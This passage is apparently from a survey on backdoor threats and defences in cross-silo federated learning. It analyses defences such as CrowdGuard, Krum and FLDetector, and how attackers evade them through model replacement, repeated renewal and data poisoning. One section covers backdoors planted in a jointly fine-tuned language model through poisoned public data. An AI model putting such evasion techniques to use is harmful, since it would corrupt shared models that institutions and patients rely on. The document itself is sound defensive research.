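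PRoVeFL's speed is better established than its protection against backdoors. In the robustness test, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near 90% with up to 40% of clients malicious, but a backdoored model can be as accurate as a clean one. The test results do not include how often the backdoor worked.

PRoVeFL may also expose client updates when it runs FLTrust. As Kasyap and colleagues write the protocol, the servers decrypt each parameter of a client's update multiplied by the secret factor and by the matching parameter of the server's reference update. A server knows its reference update, so it can divide it out wherever it is not zero, leaving the client's update times one unknown factor. The reconstruction attack divides one gradient by another, so this factor cancels. For patient A, gradients of 18, 42 and 0.3 give the same record as 6, 14 and 0.1. Kasyap and colleagues present a proof that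 the protocol keeps updates confidential, but a consortium should have a cryptographer examine this step before relying on it.

### CrowdGuard: clients inspect one another's models

A trusted execution environment, such as Intel SGX or AMD SEV, is a protected area of a processor. A program runs there in an enclave, whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read, even with administrator rights. The chip can also prove to a remote party which code the enclave is running, a process called attestation.

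Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, place enclaves at the server and at every client, mainly for cross-silo federations. Their design also avoids the problem of finding reference data, because the clients test the models on data they already have. It assumes that an attacker controls fewer than half of the clients and knows the defence. A separate attacker who wants to read the updates may control the whole server and some clients, but cannot break into an enclave. Each round works as follows:

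1. The clients train as usual and send their encrypted models to the server's enclave.
2. The server's enclave sends all the models to the enclave at each client.
3. Each client's enclave runs the models on that client's data and votes on which ones are poisoned.
4. The server's enclave combines the votes, removes the rejected models and averages the others.

A backdoored model can give normal answers on every ordinary input, so the enclaves don't rely on the final predictions. Rieger and colleagues argue that a backdoor must still change how some hidden layers respond. For each input and each layer, the enclave measures the distance $d$ between the outputs of client $k$'s model and those of the global model. It compares this with the same distance for the model of the client doing the checking, $v$, which that client takes to be clean:

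$$q = \frac{d(o_k, o_G)}{d(o_v, o_G)}, \qquad s = \operatorname{sign}(q-1)\,(q-1)^2$$

Here $o$ stands for a layer's output and $G$ for the global model. Squaring makes large deviations stand out. If the checking client's own distance is 0.10, a model at 0.12 has a ratio of 1.2 and a score of 0.04, while a model at 0.30 has a ratio of 3 and a score of 4, so a distance 2.5 times as large gives a score 100 times as large.

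The enclave averages the scores for each class of input and condenses them into one number per model. It does this twice, once with Euclidean distance and once with cosine distance, because a manipulated output may differ in length or in direction. If all the models are clean, these numbers should scatter similarly above and below their median. The enclave tests the mean, the variance and the whole distribution, and also looks for outliers. When a test fails, the enclave divides the models into two clusters, removes the smaller one and tests again, which allows it to find several different backdoors in one round.

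Attestation proves what code an enclave runs but not what data its owner feeds it, so a malicious client can still produce false votes. The server's enclave therefore divides the clients' complete lists of votes into two clusters, discards the smaller one, and adopts the most common list in the larger. Counting the votes on each model separately would be fragile because, with 49 malicious clients out of 100, mistaken votes from two honest clients would give a poisoned model a majority.

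The standard experiment used CIFAR-10, with 20 clients holding 2,560 images each and strongly non-IID data. Nine clients were malicious and trained a semantic backdoor while keeping their parameters close to the global model. These are some of the results after one round:

| Defence | Backdoor success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 0% | 62.0% |
| None | 80% | 61.5% |
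| Krum | 100% | 63.8% |
| Median | 0% | 10.0% |
| CrowdGuard | 0% | 62.0% |

The median stopped the backdoor but left a model that did no better than guessing among ten classes. CrowdGuard removed all nine poisoned models and kept all eleven honest ones. Rieger and colleagues report that it also made no errors when they varied the data distribution, the type of backdoor, the share of poisoned data and the number of clients, with up to 49 malicious clients out of 100. In the variation most relevant to a small federation, six honest and four malicious clients each had images from a different class, and CrowdGuard identified all four malicious clients.

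The one exception was the first round of training from random parameters. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but the results table implies that it rejected them all. Either way, the aggregated model did not learn the backdoor, and detection was perfect from the next round on.

These consistent results are encouraging, but they come from two datasets of small images, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, each with ten classes. A consortium would want to see the tests run on its own kind of data, where an honest hospital may differ from the others in more than its mix of classes.

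Checking 20 models took each client 29.5 seconds on average inside SGX, compared with 18.1 seconds on the same processor without an enclave and 12.8 seconds with a graphics card. This adds little time if a hospital trains for minutes or hours per round. The need to trust the hardware is a bigger drawback. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that published attacks have extracted data from enclaves, but leave such attacks out of scope because countermeasures exist. In CrowdGuard, each member's machine receives every other member's model, so a member who could break its own enclave would obtain them all. With ordinary secure aggregation, it would learn only their sum.

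### Testing outputs or partial sums

*Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (Kim, Chen and Koushanfar, 2022) proposes that the server check how the clients' models behave without reading their parameters. The defence, DifFense, feeds about 20 validation images to each client's model and divides the models into two clusters by their outputs. It changes the images step by step to push the clusters further apart, then removes the smaller cluster if the gap between the clusters is large compared with the spread of the larger one.

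In a CIFAR-10 experiment with 50 clients, 10 per round, and one to three attackers planting a semantic backdoor, DifFense detected every poisoned model and wrongly flagged fewer than 7% of honest ones. After the model reached 85% accuracy, the backdoor's success rate peaked at 10.5% with one attacker and 15.5% with three. With three attackers, the peak was above 96% under both median aggregation and a version of Krum that averages several updates.

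Kim and colleagues suggest DifFense for cases where the clients' parameters are encrypted, but do not explain how the server would query an encrypted model. A masked update is not a working model, so it gives no meaningful outputs. Changing the images also requires gradients through each client's model, which the server normally cannot compute without the parameters. The experiments show that DifFense works when the server has access to each model, but secure aggregation removes that access. DifFense could instead run inside an enclave.

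Tests on aggregates are easier to combine with secure aggregation. In BaFFLe, as Rieger and colleagues describe it, the server combines all the updates and the clients then test the resulting model on their own data. If they find a problem, the server discards the whole round. BaFFLe cannot identify which client was responsible, so an attacker can try again in every round. It also needs a series of clean rounds before it can evaluate new ones. When Rieger and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 after 30 clean rounds, the backdoor still succeeded 80% of the time.

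A server can also apply secure aggregation separately to small groups of clients and compare the groups' sums. *DSFL* (2025) combines group-based secure aggregation with two servers. Smaller groups give their members less privacy. If ten hospitals form five pairs, a hospital that learns its pair's sum can subtract its own update to obtain its partner's. In larger groups, a malicious update is a smaller part of the sum and so harder to detect. Grouping also weakens the usual assumption of an honest majority, because three malicious hospitals out of ten can contaminate three of the five sums if each is in a different pair. When the server rejects a sum, it also loses the honest partner's contribution.

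### What changes when the server is malicious

Pairwise masks protect the updates from a server that follows the protocol. A malicious server can get around them by sending different models to different clients, which Pasquini and colleagues call a model inconsistency attack. As Sultan and colleagues explain, the server chooses the models so that the sum reveals information about the target client. In the extreme case, the server sends the other clients a model that makes their updates zero. If A is the target in the earlier example, the sum is 4 + 0 + 0, and the server has A's update even though every mask cancelled correctly.

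Sultan and colleagues detect a server that sends different models to different clients by having each client send the intermediate servers a short authentication code computed from the model it received. If the codes do not match, the models differed. The check works if at least one intermediate server and two clients are trustworthy. It does not detect a harmful model that the server sends to everyone, such as the one in Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack. Their server adjusted the first layer before sending out the model and recovered more than 90% of the records from batches of several hundred on many datasets.

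A malicious server can also skip or override its own backdoor defence, so the defence gives the members no assurance. Secure aggregation makes such tampering harder to discover because it hides the evidence from the members too. If the true sum is 12 and the server announces 20, client A knows only its own contribution of 4 and can't detect the error. Kasyap and colleagues describe protocols such as VerifyNet, in which the server must prove that it added the updates correctly. But these protocols assume that the updates are legitimate, so a correct sum may still contain a client's backdoor.

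PRoVeFL and CrowdGuard go further and also verify the filter, PRoVeFL through the other servers and CrowdGuard through attestation. But the operator of CrowdGuard's server controls the enclave's network connection and can withhold messages. If four of ten hospitals are malicious and the operator withholds the models of three honest ones, the attackers hold four of the remaining seven votes. The enclave would still run the code that the members approved, but that code depends on an honest majority, which would be gone. To prevent this, the code would have to stop the round when members are missing, which would let any member halt training by going offline.

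## What changes when the clients are a few institutions?

Much research on federated backdoors assumes that the server samples clients from a large pool. In a consortium of hospitals or banks, the same members usually take part in every round, and the server knows who they are. Avent and colleagues compare the two settings, and five of their characteristics matter for security. The last column of this table adds who gains from each one in a cross-silo federation:

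| Characteristic | Cross-silo | Cross-device | Who gains in cross-silo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Typically 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion | Attacker: each client has a larger share of the average, and the server has fewer honest updates for comparison |
| Availability | Almost all clients, almost always | A fraction at any one time | Attacker: can act in every round |
| Identity | The server can address each client by name | The server cannot address clients individually | Defender: can trace an update and exclude its sender |
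| Memory across rounds | A client may take part in every round and keep information from earlier ones | A client probably takes part only once | Both: the server can build up a history, and the attacker can renew the backdoor |
| Reliability | Relatively reliable | 5% or more of a round's clients fail or drop out | Defender: a missing client is noticeable |

### One attacker's share of the average

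Suppose one million phones train a model, an attacker controls 0.01% of them (100 phones), and the server samples 1,000 phones per round. The probability that a round includes at least one of the attacker's phones is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

The attacker is therefore absent from about nine rounds in ten. When one of the phones does take part, its update makes up 0.1% of an equally weighted average.

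One compromised bank among 20 takes part in every round and supplies 5% of each average. Over 100 rounds, the attacker with the phones submits about 10 updates, while the attacker in the bank submits 100, each with 50 times the weight. An attacker would need to control about 50,000 phones to supply 5% of the average.

Each member makes up a larger share of a smaller federation, 10% with ten members and 25% with four. Real medical federations can be this small. Malkani (2026) notes in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* that the seven healthcare datasets in the FLamby benchmark each come from two to six institutions.

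Weighting by number of records can give one member still more influence. In Fed-ISIC2019, a FLamby dataset of dermatology images from six centres, the largest centre holds 53.4% of the training images. A weighted median is the value at which the accumulated weight reaches half, so it always equals this centre's value, whatever the other five send. When Malkani made the centre malicious, the attack itself lowered accuracy by 25.1 percentage points under the weighted median and 3.8 under the unweighted one. Malkani's attacks were untargeted, but a backdoor in the centre's update would pass through a weighted median in the same way.

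Simulations have to specify how often the attacker takes part. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes a fixed pool of compromised clients from a single attacker who appears every n-th round. The fixed pool, with every client participating in every round, best represents a consortium. The attack then lasts until the members discover it or training ends.

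Some experiments designed for large federations already come close to this setting. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), several malicious clients each train on one piece of a trigger. *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) notes that DBA's original repeated-attack experiments on images included every attacker in every round, while most later work samples clients at random. It cites Dao and colleagues, who attribute DBA's weakness under random sampling to the attackers no longer taking part together. Colluding institutions would not have that problem.

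Repeated participation can also make up for having fewer attackers. In one set of experiments with enlarged updates, Lian and colleagues found that a single attacker who poisoned the model four times came within 6.1 percentage points of the attack success rate of four attackers.

### Why the backdoor does not have to last

An attacker with a few phones may take part in only one training round, so the backdoor has to survive the honest training that follows. Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied this case. The backdoor worked almost every time immediately after the attack, then gradually weakened. Backdoors planted early in training disappeared quickly because the honest participants' combined update was still large. Those planted near convergence lasted much longer because honest updates mostly cancel out by then.

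A malicious institution can renew the backdoor in every round. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of honest training removes 10% of a backdoor's effect. The institution then has to restore only that 10% each round. An attacker who controls phones takes part about once every ten rounds, and only 35% of the effect is left by then. The institution also takes part in the last rounds before the members release the model, and backdoors inserted in those rounds last longest.

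Attacks that look impractical when the clients are phones may work in a consortium. Bagdasaryan and colleagues criticise an attack by Bhagoji and colleagues because the attacker has to take part in every round to maintain the backdoor, but a consortium member does that anyway.

How long a backdoor lasts still matters after the members discover and expel the attacker. Lian and colleagues call success during continued poisoning "exposure, not persistence", and found that 12 of the 19 attack studies they reviewed report no period of purely honest training after the poisoning. Some backdoors do survive honest training. FCBA, which gives 14 clients overlapping combinations of trigger parts, still had an attack success rate of 79.5% on CIFAR-10 after 120 honest rounds. Further honest training may not remove a backdoor, so members who expel an attacker should also repair the model or return to a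 version from before the compromise.

### Model replacement and what a norm limit leaves of it

Averaging dilutes a malicious update. Suppose 20 equally weighted banks train a model with one parameter, currently 2.0, and the server's learning rate is 1. An attacker at one bank has a backdoored model whose parameter is 2.5. If the attacker sends the ordinary update of +0.5, it moves the average by only 0.025.

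In model replacement, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced, the attacker enlarges its update to cancel the averaging. Honest updates roughly cancel each other near convergence, so the attacker has to multiply its update by about $1/(\eta p)$, where $p$ is the client's weight and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. If $\eta p = 0.25$, for example, an ordinary update of +10 moves the global model by only about 2.5. With a learning rate of 1, the factor is 1,000 for one phone among 1,000 and 20 for one bank among 20. For the largest centre in Fed-ISIC2019, weighted by its number of images, it is only 1.9, so the enlarged update might not have an unusually large norm.

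Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server adds up the updates with any fixed non-zero weights, one malicious client can make the result whatever it likes. The client needs to know the other updates to subtract their contribution and add its own.

To enforce a norm limit $S$, the server shortens every longer update to length $S$. One client among $n$ can then move an equally weighted average by at most $S/n$ per round, and enlarging an update beyond $S$ gives an attacker no more influence. With a limit of 0.5, the server cuts the update of +10 to +0.5, and the attacker again moves the average by 0.025.

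However, a limit that is adequate for phones may only delay a bank, because the attacker can push in the same direction in every round. If the honest updates cancel out, 20 rounds would cover the full distance of 0.5. This is a best case for the attacker, because honest training usually works against the backdoor. Under the same limit, one of the phones moves the average by 0.0005 each time it takes part, so the attacker would need 1,000 appearances. These would take about 10,000 rounds, the upper end of the range Avent and colleagues give for training a cross-device model.

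Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping combined with random noise on a word-prediction model with 1,000 participants per round. The attack remained effective when the attacker controlled at least 50 of them, or 5%, though it worked better for some trigger sentences than for others. Clipping and noise strong enough to stop the attack greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary text. One bank among 20 is also 5% of the participants, but the comparison is imperfect because the average of 950 honest participants' updates varies much less than the average of 19.

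### Finding outliers among a few dissimilar clients

Robust aggregation and outlier detection work best against updates that are far from the honest ones. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hammer and Anvil* that any such defence that still lets the model learn must also let through malicious updates with small enough deviations. How small the deviations must be depends on how much the honest clients differ from each other.

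Institutions can differ a lot, and having only a few of them makes it harder for the server to judge whether an unusual update is legitimate. Among 1,000 phones, an unusual user probably has others like them who send similar updates. The only children's hospital among ten members has no such peers, and the server can compare its update with just nine others.

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine detection defences against DBA on six datasets. Their default setup had 100 clients, 30% of them malicious, with 25 taking part in each round. They counted a defence as successful if it kept the attack success rate below 20% and reduced main-task accuracy by no more than 3%. The defences were much less effective when clients held different mixes of classes, as specialised hospitals would. FLAME and FreqFed, two of the best defences, succeeded in most settings, but under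 the strongest class imbalance the attack success rate still exceeded 90%.

Adding different amounts of noise to each client's images had little effect. This suggests that differences between scanners may matter less than differences between patients, although Ye and colleagues say their tests of this kind are too simple to settle the question.

Their closest test to a group of banks used loan applications divided among 51 clients by the applicant's state. The clients' data differed in both amount and features. Of the nine defences, only FL-Defender and FoolsGold succeeded.

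Ye and colleagues also obtained much worse results for CrowdGuard than Rieger and colleagues, who reported almost no errors even with strongly non-IID data. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 90% when clients had different mixes of classes or different amounts of data. They explain that an honest model trained mostly on one class tends to predict that class, which makes it look like a backdoored model to a client with other data. Rieger and colleagues used 20 clients and a different attack, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

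In the most extreme case, Ye and colleagues gave each honest client images from a single class, while the attackers put a false label on unusual images. No client could tell from its own data whether another client's labels were correct. Only FoolsGold, which looks for clients whose updates are suspiciously alike, stopped the attack. The attackers' updates were alike because they trained on similar images. FoolsGold would be little help against a single malicious hospital, because no other attacker would be sending similar updates.

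Large differences between honest clients also make malicious updates harder to detect. Malkani tested an untargeted attack that shifts every parameter by only one standard deviation of the honest updates. In a heart-disease federation of four hospitals, the attack lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 0.3 percentage points under plain averaging and by 9.5 points when the server used the median as a defence.

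### Krum's score and its minimum number of clients

Krum, the rule by Blanchard and colleagues that keeps the update closest to its neighbours, has an explicit minimum number of clients. With $n$ clients, of which the server expects up to $m$ to be malicious, each update gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-m-2$ other updates closest to update $i$. The server uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

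Suppose five hospitals train a one-parameter model and the server allows for one malicious client, so each score counts the two nearest neighbours:

| Hospital | Update | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.04 and 0.36 | 0.40 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.04 and 0.16 | 0.20 |
| C | 1.6 | 0.16 and 0.16 | 0.32 |
| D, a children's hospital | 4.0 | 4.00 and 5.76 | 9.76 |
| E, malicious | 2.0 | 0.16 and 0.64 | 0.80 |

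Krum chooses B. The malicious update does not win, but the honest children's hospital has a score 12 times as high as the attacker's.

Krum's guarantee requires $2m+2<n$. At most $m$ of an update's $n-m-2$ neighbours can be malicious, so at least $n-2m-2$ are honest. The condition makes this number at least one, which ties the winning update to an honest one. It is stricter than requiring an honest majority:

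| Clients | Malicious clients in the largest possible minority | Malicious clients Krum allows | Limit on honest spread at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 24% |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 11% |
| 20 | 9 | 8 | 3.5% |

With four hospitals, Krum cannot guarantee protection against even one attacker. If the server uses it anyway with $m=1$, each score counts only one neighbour, so Krum selects an update from the closest pair. The malicious hospital's update then needs to resemble only one honest hospital's update. Bulyan, a stricter rule built on Krum, needs at least seven clients to tolerate one attacker, more than any FLamby federation has.

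The last column of the table comes from another condition in the proof. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent estimates of the same true gradient $g$, as they would be if all clients drew their data from the same source. If $\sigma$ is the root-mean-square distance of an honest update from $g$, the guarantee requires

$$c\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert, \qquad c = \sqrt{2\left(n-m+\frac{m(n-m-2)+m^2(n-m-1)}{n-2m-2}\right)}$$

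With 20 clients and 8 attackers, $c$ is about 28, so the spread must be less than 3.5% of the gradient's length. With one attacker among 20, the limit is 15%. Larger batches reduce random variation, but a children's hospital and a cardiac clinic have different gradients however many records they use.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a bound for a slightly adapted Krum that does not require identical data. The squared distance between the chosen update and the honest average is at most $6(n-m)/(n-2m)$ times the honest clients' average squared distance from that average. With $n = 20$ clients, $m = 8$ of them attackers, the factor is 18, so the chosen update can be about four times as far from the honest average as a typical honest update. This guarantee is weak if the hospitals differ a lot, and a backdoor might fit within the bound.

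Choosing a single update, as Krum does, has two other drawbacks. If the chosen update is malicious, it takes effect in full, so the attacker has no need to enlarge it. Even without an attacker, the model learns from only one institution per round. In a breast-cancer survival federation of six regions, Malkani found that the model ranked 69.0% of patient pairs in the right order with Krum, compared with 82.0% with plain averaging. Krum also favoured the smallest region, which had 40 patients.

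### The cost of excluding an honest specialist

The Swiss hospital in Malkani's heart-disease federation is a real example of an honest outlier. It contributes 30 training patients, 6% of the total, and its updates are the furthest from the others. The unweighted robust rules gave it 49% to 66% of the influence it would have had under equal weights, and the weighted median gave it none.

A consortium cannot assume that a robust rule mainly affects members with little data. In Fed-ISIC2019, the largest centre's updates were further from the others, and the unweighted median cut its influence to 48% of an equal share. The smallest centre gained influence.

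To measure the cost of losing an institution, Malkani compared three kinds of training run: all members honest, one member absent, and that member malicious. The difference between the first two is the loss from missing data, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the attack. These are the results for the unweighted median, in points out of 100:

| Federation | Institution and its share of the data | Change from missing data | Further change from the attack |
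|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 4 hospitals | Cleveland, 41% | −19.1 | +0.3 |
| Heart disease, 4 hospitals | Hungary, 35% | −17.6 | −1.6 |
| Breast cancer, 6 regions | Northeast, 29% | −4.4 | −3.6 |
| Dermatology, 6 centres | Centre 0, 53% | −7.5 | −3.8 |

If a detector wrongly excluded Cleveland, the other hospitals would lose 19 points of accuracy, almost as much as if Cleveland attacked. False alarms can therefore do a lot of damage when each member holds a large part of the data. The table cannot show whether that risk is worth taking to stop a backdoor, because a backdoor can do serious harm without lowering accuracy.

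Excluding a hospital can reduce accuracy even more for its own patients. Malkani took models trained without one hospital's data and tested them on that hospital's patients. Accuracy fell by up to 34.4 points in the heart-disease federation and up to 42.0 in the dermatology one. For a specialist hospital, this could remove the main reason for joining.

### Using identity and history

A server operator who knows each institution by name can ask the children's hospital why its updates are unusual, rather than judge them by statistics alone. The members can also agree in advance to allow an audit in such a case. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, note that organisations can settle the terms of cooperation in binding contracts, although they discuss this for sharing profits. The operator of a network of phones has no comparable way to question one anonymous device.

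Repeated participation also lets the server compare a client with its own past. FLDetector, one of the defences that Ye and colleagues tested, predicts each client's next update from its last one and the recent change in the global model:

$$\hat{\Delta}_k^t = \Delta_k^{t-1} + H\,(\theta^t-\theta^{t-1})$$

Here $H$ estimates how updates change as the global model changes. The server uses it to predict each client's updates, and treats a client as malicious if its actual updates differ too much from the predictions. This requires repeated updates from the same client, so it doesn't work when the server rarely receives updates from the same phone twice.

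Using each client's past updates could help a specialist whose updates are unusual but change predictably. However, FLDetector uses a single $H$ for all clients, so its predictions become less accurate when the clients' data differ. It detected malicious clients under most non-IID conditions but failed under the strongest class imbalance. When each honest client had only one class, the malicious clients' updates were more predictable than those of the honest clients.

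FLDetector also needs several rounds of history before it can exclude a client. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the backdoor's success rate rose rapidly during those rounds and fell only slowly after detection began. An attacker inside a member institution from the start can act throughout this period, and the institution's record will contain no honest behaviour to compare later updates with.

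## Who could attack a federation of institutions?

To attack a consortium, someone has to control a member's training or at least tamper with its data. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that an attacker is unlikely to gain control of an institution's training in practice, and that tampering with data alone does no harm. Huang and colleagues drew on this work when they called security a less important problem for institutions than for phones. If that is right, a consortium has little need for backdoor defences. But the argument applies much better to outside intruders than to members and their employees, and the experiment behind it did not include backdoors.

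### The argument that model poisoning is impractical

The argument has four premises:

1. To poison a model directly, an attacker has to break into a client completely and alter its updates.
2. The attacker has to stay there for a long time, because these attacks continue over many rounds and adapt to the current model.
3. The clients in a cross-silo federation are large organisations with professionally maintained software, and contracts bind them.
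4. Either several members have to collude and risk a breach of contract, or one party has to hack and risk criminal liability.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that model poisoning is not a practical threat to cross-silo learning. They argue that the well-known data breaches at large companies were short-lived and the hackers only stole information, whereas a model poisoner has to change how the company's systems work.

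They also argue that an attacker who could hijack a huge number of phones and keep up with a changing training system could make money more directly, for example through stolen logins or ransomware. This applies at least as well to banks, since an intruder with lasting control of a bank's computers would have simpler ways to profit than corrupting its fraud detector. But a backdoor in a shared detector would work at all ten banks in the earlier example, including nine that the intruder never entered.

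*XFED* (2026) also treats collusion between institutions as unrealistic. In the collusive attacks it describes, one attacker prepares a malicious update and shares it with the others, and they all submit nearly identical copies. But *XFED* also proposes an untargeted attack in which the malicious clients don't coordinate, and calls such attacks a significant threat.

### The experiment with 50 institutions

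Shejwalkar and colleagues ruled out model poisoning in cross-silo learning, so they tested that setting only against data poisoning. In these tests, the attacker cannot see the global model and changes the data once, before training starts. Only their experiments with phones use the stronger attacker, who sees the current model and alters updates round after round.

The simulated federation had 50 institutions, all of which took part in every round. Each institution collected data from the same number of users (a bank's customers, for example), and the attackers were among these users. Each attacker supplied 100 times as much data as an average user, all with false labels. The attackers either replaced each label according to a fixed rule or chose the label that a stand-in model considered least likely. As a worst case, the institutions trained on all the data they received without inspecting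 it.

The malicious users were either spread evenly across the institutions or concentrated in a few. For example, 50 malicious users could be customers of 50 different banks, or they could be all the customers of one bank. Damage was the drop in the highest accuracy the model reached during training.

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe the damage as negligible, even under plain averaging, whether the malicious users are concentrated in a few institutions or spread out. They attribute this to honest institutions outweighing the few bad ones in the first case, and honest users outweighing malicious ones inside each institution in the second. They plot these cross-silo results without giving figures in the text, but report that in their cross-device experiments, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%.

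Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% the highest practical share of malicious users for data poisoning. If each of those users supplies 100 times the usual amount of data in this design, about 9% of all records are poisoned. That many wrong labels may have little effect on a model's overall accuracy, but could be more than enough for a backdoor.

### Why a backdoor is a different case

An untargeted attacker has to compete with honest data on every kind of input, whereas a backdoor attacker only has to train the model to respond to a trigger. The honest members' records may contain no examples that counteract that training. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge the difference in an appendix, where they write that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor even into a system with state-of-the-art defences, although the same technique achieves nothing as an untargeted attack on an undefended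 one. Huang and colleagues omit this distinction when they cite the work as evidence that poisoning has little effect on cross-silo learning.

A backdoor attacker may not need long-term access either. Dao and colleagues test both repeated attacks and model replacement by malicious clients that take part in a single round. If the server doesn't limit the norm of client updates, an intruder who controlled a bank's client for one round shortly before the model's release could plant a backdoor. The contrast between short data breaches and long poisoning campaigns is then much weaker.

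A backdoor does not necessarily require collusion either. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves cite work by Bhagoji and colleagues in which one malicious client made the global model misclassify a chosen example with 100% success under plain averaging. There is less evidence from simulated consortia. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) tested a CIFAR-10 federation of 20 participants, four of them persistent attackers, and found backdoor attacks viable. Four malicious banks out of 20 would require either a conspiracy or an intruder with access to all four, so this result does not show what one bank could do alone.

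A bank has more incentive to plant a backdoor in the shared fraud detector than to ruin it, because a bank that plants a backdoor keeps the accurate model it joined the consortium to get. The threat of legal action can still deter the bank, but only if someone is likely to find the backdoor and trace it. Ordinary accuracy tests will not find the backdoor and secure aggregation hides its source, so the contract also needs to provide for audits.

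### Members, employees and intruders

The phrase "malicious client" covers several kinds of people, who start with different access and face different obstacles:

| Attacker | Access at the start | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Member institution acting deliberately | Its own data, training and updates | Contract and criminal liability |
| Employee of a member | Whatever the job allows | Internal controls and colleagues |
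| Outside intruder | None | The institution's security |
| Several members in collusion | The data, training and updates of each | Every participant shares the legal risk and has to keep the secret |
| Customer, patient or data supplier | The records they provide | Data inspection, and no view of the model |

The assumptions about break-ins and maintained software apply mainly to outside intruders. An employee who runs the hospital's training code does not have to break in and may have access throughout the project. The contract binds the hospital, which may know nothing about the attack. Professional maintenance helps only if it includes controls on the maintainers, such as a second person who reviews changes to the training code.

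Specialists disagree about which of these attackers to worry about. McWeeney (2026), in *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance*, draws on work with the US National Cancer Institute's (NCI) federated network. McWeeney considers a malicious individual inside an academic medical centre unlikely, and sees more risk at the level of organisations when a federation includes external partners. Shejwalkar and colleagues think organisations are unlikely to attack because they have signed contracts.

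Neither paper cites a documented poisoning of a real federation, so both assessments rely on judgement about costs and motives. A lack of known cases would be weak evidence of safety, because a consortium that never looks for backdoors won't find any.

### When the attacker also controls the server

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider how an attacker could gain control of a double-digit percentage of phones. One of the more plausible ways is to be an insider at the company behind the app, but such a person could probably control the aggregation server as well. The attack would then fall outside the threat model that most research on defences uses, which assumes that the server is trustworthy.

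The percentage does not apply to a small consortium, where an attacker inside a single bank can reach it without access to the server. The remark does apply when an attacker compromises several members through something they share. If one supplier maintains the federated learning software for all ten banks and the server, a malicious employee of that supplier could compromise all of them at once. Robust aggregation would not help, because the attacker could switch it off.

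The same problem can arise at the institution that leads a project. In McWeeney's description of the NCI network, a "prime site" sets up the network and is assumed to be responsible for the model. Its lead researcher may also want to send custom training code to the other sites. Administrators at those sites can see the code as a threat to their data and systems, but if they forbid it, the lead researcher has to ask them to install every change. An insider at the prime site could therefore influence both the server and the clients. An attacker at a receiving site could also modify the code to extract data or degrade the model.

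### Is a malicious minority a safe assumption?

Defences that compare clients with one another usually need most of them to be honest. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, state-of-the-art untargeted attacks assume that the attacker controls up to 25% of clients, and defences assume up to 50%. For Google's keyboard app, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. The researchers propose much lower limits of 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning.

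Such small percentages have no meaning for ten banks, where a single compromised member already makes up the 10% that Dao and colleagues assume.

*PPFPL* (2025), a defence designed for cross-silo learning, assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious, and considers this realistic because large organisations have reputations to protect. Reputation is a good reason to expect few deliberate attackers, but it does not explain why the limit should be one half, and it does little to stop an intruder or a disloyal employee. The threat model also excludes malicious employees at the organisations that run the aggregator and verifier, although an insider there could do more damage than one at a single client.

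The assumption of an honest majority is safest when members fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten hospitals has a 5% chance of falling under an attacker's control. If these events are independent, the probability that the attacker controls five or more is about 1 in 16,000. But if all ten use the same software supplier, which has a 1% chance of being compromised, the probability of losing the honest majority is at least 1 in 100. Members who want to rely on a majority should therefore find out which suppliers and administrators they share.

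### Poisoned data at honest institutions

A federation can also train a backdoor into its model without any malicious member. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies clients that jointly fine-tune a language model on questions and answers. The attacker puts poisoned examples on public platforms or contributes them to crowd-sourced datasets, and honest clients then collect the examples and train on them. The server also follows the protocol. The attacker doesn't have to break into an institution or sign a contract, and Zhao and colleagues cite work that puts the cost of injecting such data at no more than $100.

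Small amounts of poisoned data can add up because they push every client's update in the same direction. Suppose ten hospitals send updates for one parameter, five of them +0.3 and five −0.3. If poisoned data adds 0.1 to every update, the values become +0.4 and −0.2, and both the average and the median rise from 0 to 0.1. The hospitals' updates differ from one another by as much as before, so comparing them does not reveal the poisoning.

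To measure this effect, Zhao and colleagues define a backdoor signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert P_v\Delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - P_v\Delta \rVert^2}$$

$\Delta$ is the global update, and $P_v\Delta$ is its component in the backdoor's direction $v$. If the global update is (3, 1) and the backdoor lies along the second parameter, the ratio is 1/9. The estimate of $v$ is the average update of the affected clients minus that of the clean clients. A real server could not compute this estimate, because its operator does not know which clients hold poisoned data.

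In the experiments, the ratio rose quickly, peaked and then slowly declined. Once the model has learned the backdoor, the poisoned examples cause few errors, so they hardly affect later updates. The affected clients then look much like the clean ones, so a server that starts checking late in training may find nothing unusual even though the backdoor is already in the model.

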